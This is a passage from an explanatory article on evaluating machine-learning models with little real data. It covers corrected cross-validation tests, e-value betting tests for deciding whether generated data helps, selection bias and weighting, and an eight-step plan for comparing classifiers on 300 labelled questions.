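For 50 splits that each hold out a tenth of the data, the correction makes the variance 6.6 times larger. In an example with 50 paired differences in *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), it raises the p-value from 0.000055 to 0.091. The correction relies on the older approximation, so the results of Eve and colleagues suggest it may sometimes be too cautious.

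*Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) describes another popular test, which splits the data in half five times. It suits this problem less well because each split would leave only 100 real questions for estimating the weights.

### Collecting test data until the answer is clear

If the first batch of test questions is inconclusive, the firm could label more. But with an ordinary test, checking the p-value after each batch and stopping once it is low enough produces too many false positives.

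An e-value avoids this problem. It is a non-negative number calculated from the data, and its average is at most 1 if there is no real improvement. It works like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets on the weighted model. The firm can check the e-value after every question and stop when it reaches 10. If the weighted model is no better, the chance of such a false positive is at most 10%, however many questions the firm checks.

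For example, the gambler could stake 40% of the current wealth each time exactly one model is right. A win for the weighted model multiplies the wealth by 1.4, and a loss multiplies it by 0.6. After 14 wins and 6 losses, the wealth is 1.4¹⁴ × 0.6⁶ ≈ 5.2. If the wealth has not reached 10 at any point, the firm can continue with new questions.

Tao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?*, use e-values to test whether adding generated data to a real training set improves a model. One test bets directly on the average difference in loss, as in the example. Their new method, aeSFT, works differently:

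1. Take a batch of new real test examples. For each, subtract the loss of the model trained with generated data from the loss of the model trained without it.
2. Flip the sign of each difference at random and average the results.
3. Increase the wealth if this average is below the original one, and reduce it otherwise.
4. Repeat the flips until the wealth stops growing appreciably or the batch has lost half its starting wealth.
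5. Carry the wealth over to a new batch, which is larger if the last one ended in a loss. Stop when the total reaches 10 or the test data run out.

The table shows results with a 10% limit on false positives. A useful data set is one that truly improved the model.

| Task | One test example | Useful data sets detected | Average test examples used on useful sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification with five features | One labelled input | 61% | 1,024 |
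| Scheduling network traffic | A run of 60 time steps | 78% | 88 |
| Predicting radio signal, squared error | A whole map | 51% | 227 |
| Predicting radio signal, area of strong signal | A whole map | 93% | 40 |

False positives stayed below 10% in every task, and were about 3% in classification. The new method usually needed less data than the direct bet, which detected only 4 of 123 useful data sets in the third task even with 400 maps. In the fourth task, the direct bet did about as well. A paired t-test with a fixed sample size had similar power to aeSFT, but the user can't add data after seeing the result.

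The classification task is closest to the firm's problem. In that task, the average was over 1,000 real test examples, with a first batch of 200. The generated sets had only 50 examples, so larger effects might need less data. In the other tasks, each test example carried much more information than one labelled question.

The guarantee for aeSFT assumes that the differences are symmetric around zero when the data are useless. Interpreting a positive result also requires that generated data do no harm on average, which the firm can't assume. For error rates, the direct bet is a simple alternative that needs neither assumption.

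### When the real sample does not represent real use

All these tests estimate performance on questions like those in the real sample. If staff labelled only last winter's messages, or skipped the confusing ones, a precise result may still be wrong for current customers. Baygin and colleagues point out that repeating cross-validation cannot fix this. They also warn against counting related records as independent. For example, 600 brain recordings from 30 people count as only 30 independent cases when the claim is about new people. Likewise, the firm should keep all messages from one customer on the same side of every split.

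If the firm has an archive of recent messages, it can use the same balance checks to compare the archive with its labelled sample. It can then weight the test questions to match the archive. *Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias* (2017) notes, however, that large weights make the estimate less precise. Suppose 80 of the 100 test questions are short, but only half of current messages are. With error rates of 5% on short questions and 25% on long ones, the weighted estimate has a standard error of 5.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for 100 representative questions.

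Weighting also cannot correct for reasons a message was labelled that do not appear in its text. Ulichney and Coston simulated a hidden factor that affected both whether a case had a label and what the label was. As its influence grew, every method they tested became more biased. They stress that one cannot tell directly from the data whether such a factor exists. It is safer to draw messages at random and label every one, including the difficult ones.

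An unrepresentative sample can also make the weights harmful. One test in *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* used data from chemical sensors that aged over three years. The density-ratio weights were meant to match the training data to a validation set, but that set differed from the later test data. With data generated by the paper's own method, these weights lowered accuracy from 68.0% to 62.4%. Giving every example in a cluster the same weight, based on the cluster's losses and density, instead raised accuracy to 69.1%.

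### A plan for 300 labelled questions

This plan assumes a small classifier on frozen embeddings, which takes so little compute that it can be trained hundreds of times. The numerical limits are reasonable starting points rather than established standards.

1. **Draw and split the sample.** Choose 300 recent messages at random and label them all. Reserve 100 for the final test and use the other 200 for everything else. Use none of the 300 as prompts. Testing on 200 would be more precise but would leave only 100 for training and weighting.
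2. **Write down the rules.** Decide which methods to compare and the smallest gain that would justify the extra work, such as two points.
3. **Check the generated labels.** Have staff label 100 generated questions without seeing the generated labels. If many are wrong, improve the prompts or relabel the data before estimating any weights.
4. **Check the weights.** Estimate density-ratio weights from a few features, with cross-fitting, and cap them at ten times their average. Drop them if the effective sample size is below 200 or the weighted averages are no closer to held-out real ones than the unweighted averages are.
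5. **Compare four methods.** Run five-fold cross-validation ten times on the 200 questions, with the same splits for every method:
   - real questions only, with a well-tuned penalty
   - real and generated questions with equal weights
   - one weight for all the generated data, chosen from five values
   - capped density-ratio weights, combined with one overall weight
6. **Prefer the simpler method.** Start with real questions only and work down the list. Switch to a later method only if it beats the current choice by at least the smallest worthwhile gain and by more than one corrected standard error. If the differences between splits have a standard deviation of 4 points, the corrected standard error is 2.1 points, compared with 0.6 without the correction. Choose the overall weight inside each training set, so that the held-out questions do not influence it.
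7. **Run the final test once.** Train the chosen method and the best simpler one on all 200 questions, then compare them on the reserved 100. Fix the stake for the betting test beforehand. If real questions alone won in step 6, use the 100 only to estimate that model's accuracy and stop there.
8. **Stop or collect more labels.** Adopt the more complicated method if the wealth reaches 10. If it does not, either keep the simpler method or continue the same bet on newly labelled questions, without changing either model. Set a limit in advance, such as 500 test questions in total, and keep the simpler method if the wealth has not reached 10 by then.

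If the models differ on a tenth of questions and the true gain is 4 points, reaching 10 with a 40% stake takes about 280 test questions on average. If the gain is 2 points, it takes about 1,140 even with the best fixed stake (20%). So when the gain is small, the firm will often have to stop without an answer, and labelling 500 more questions for training may improve the classifier more than finding out which weights are best.
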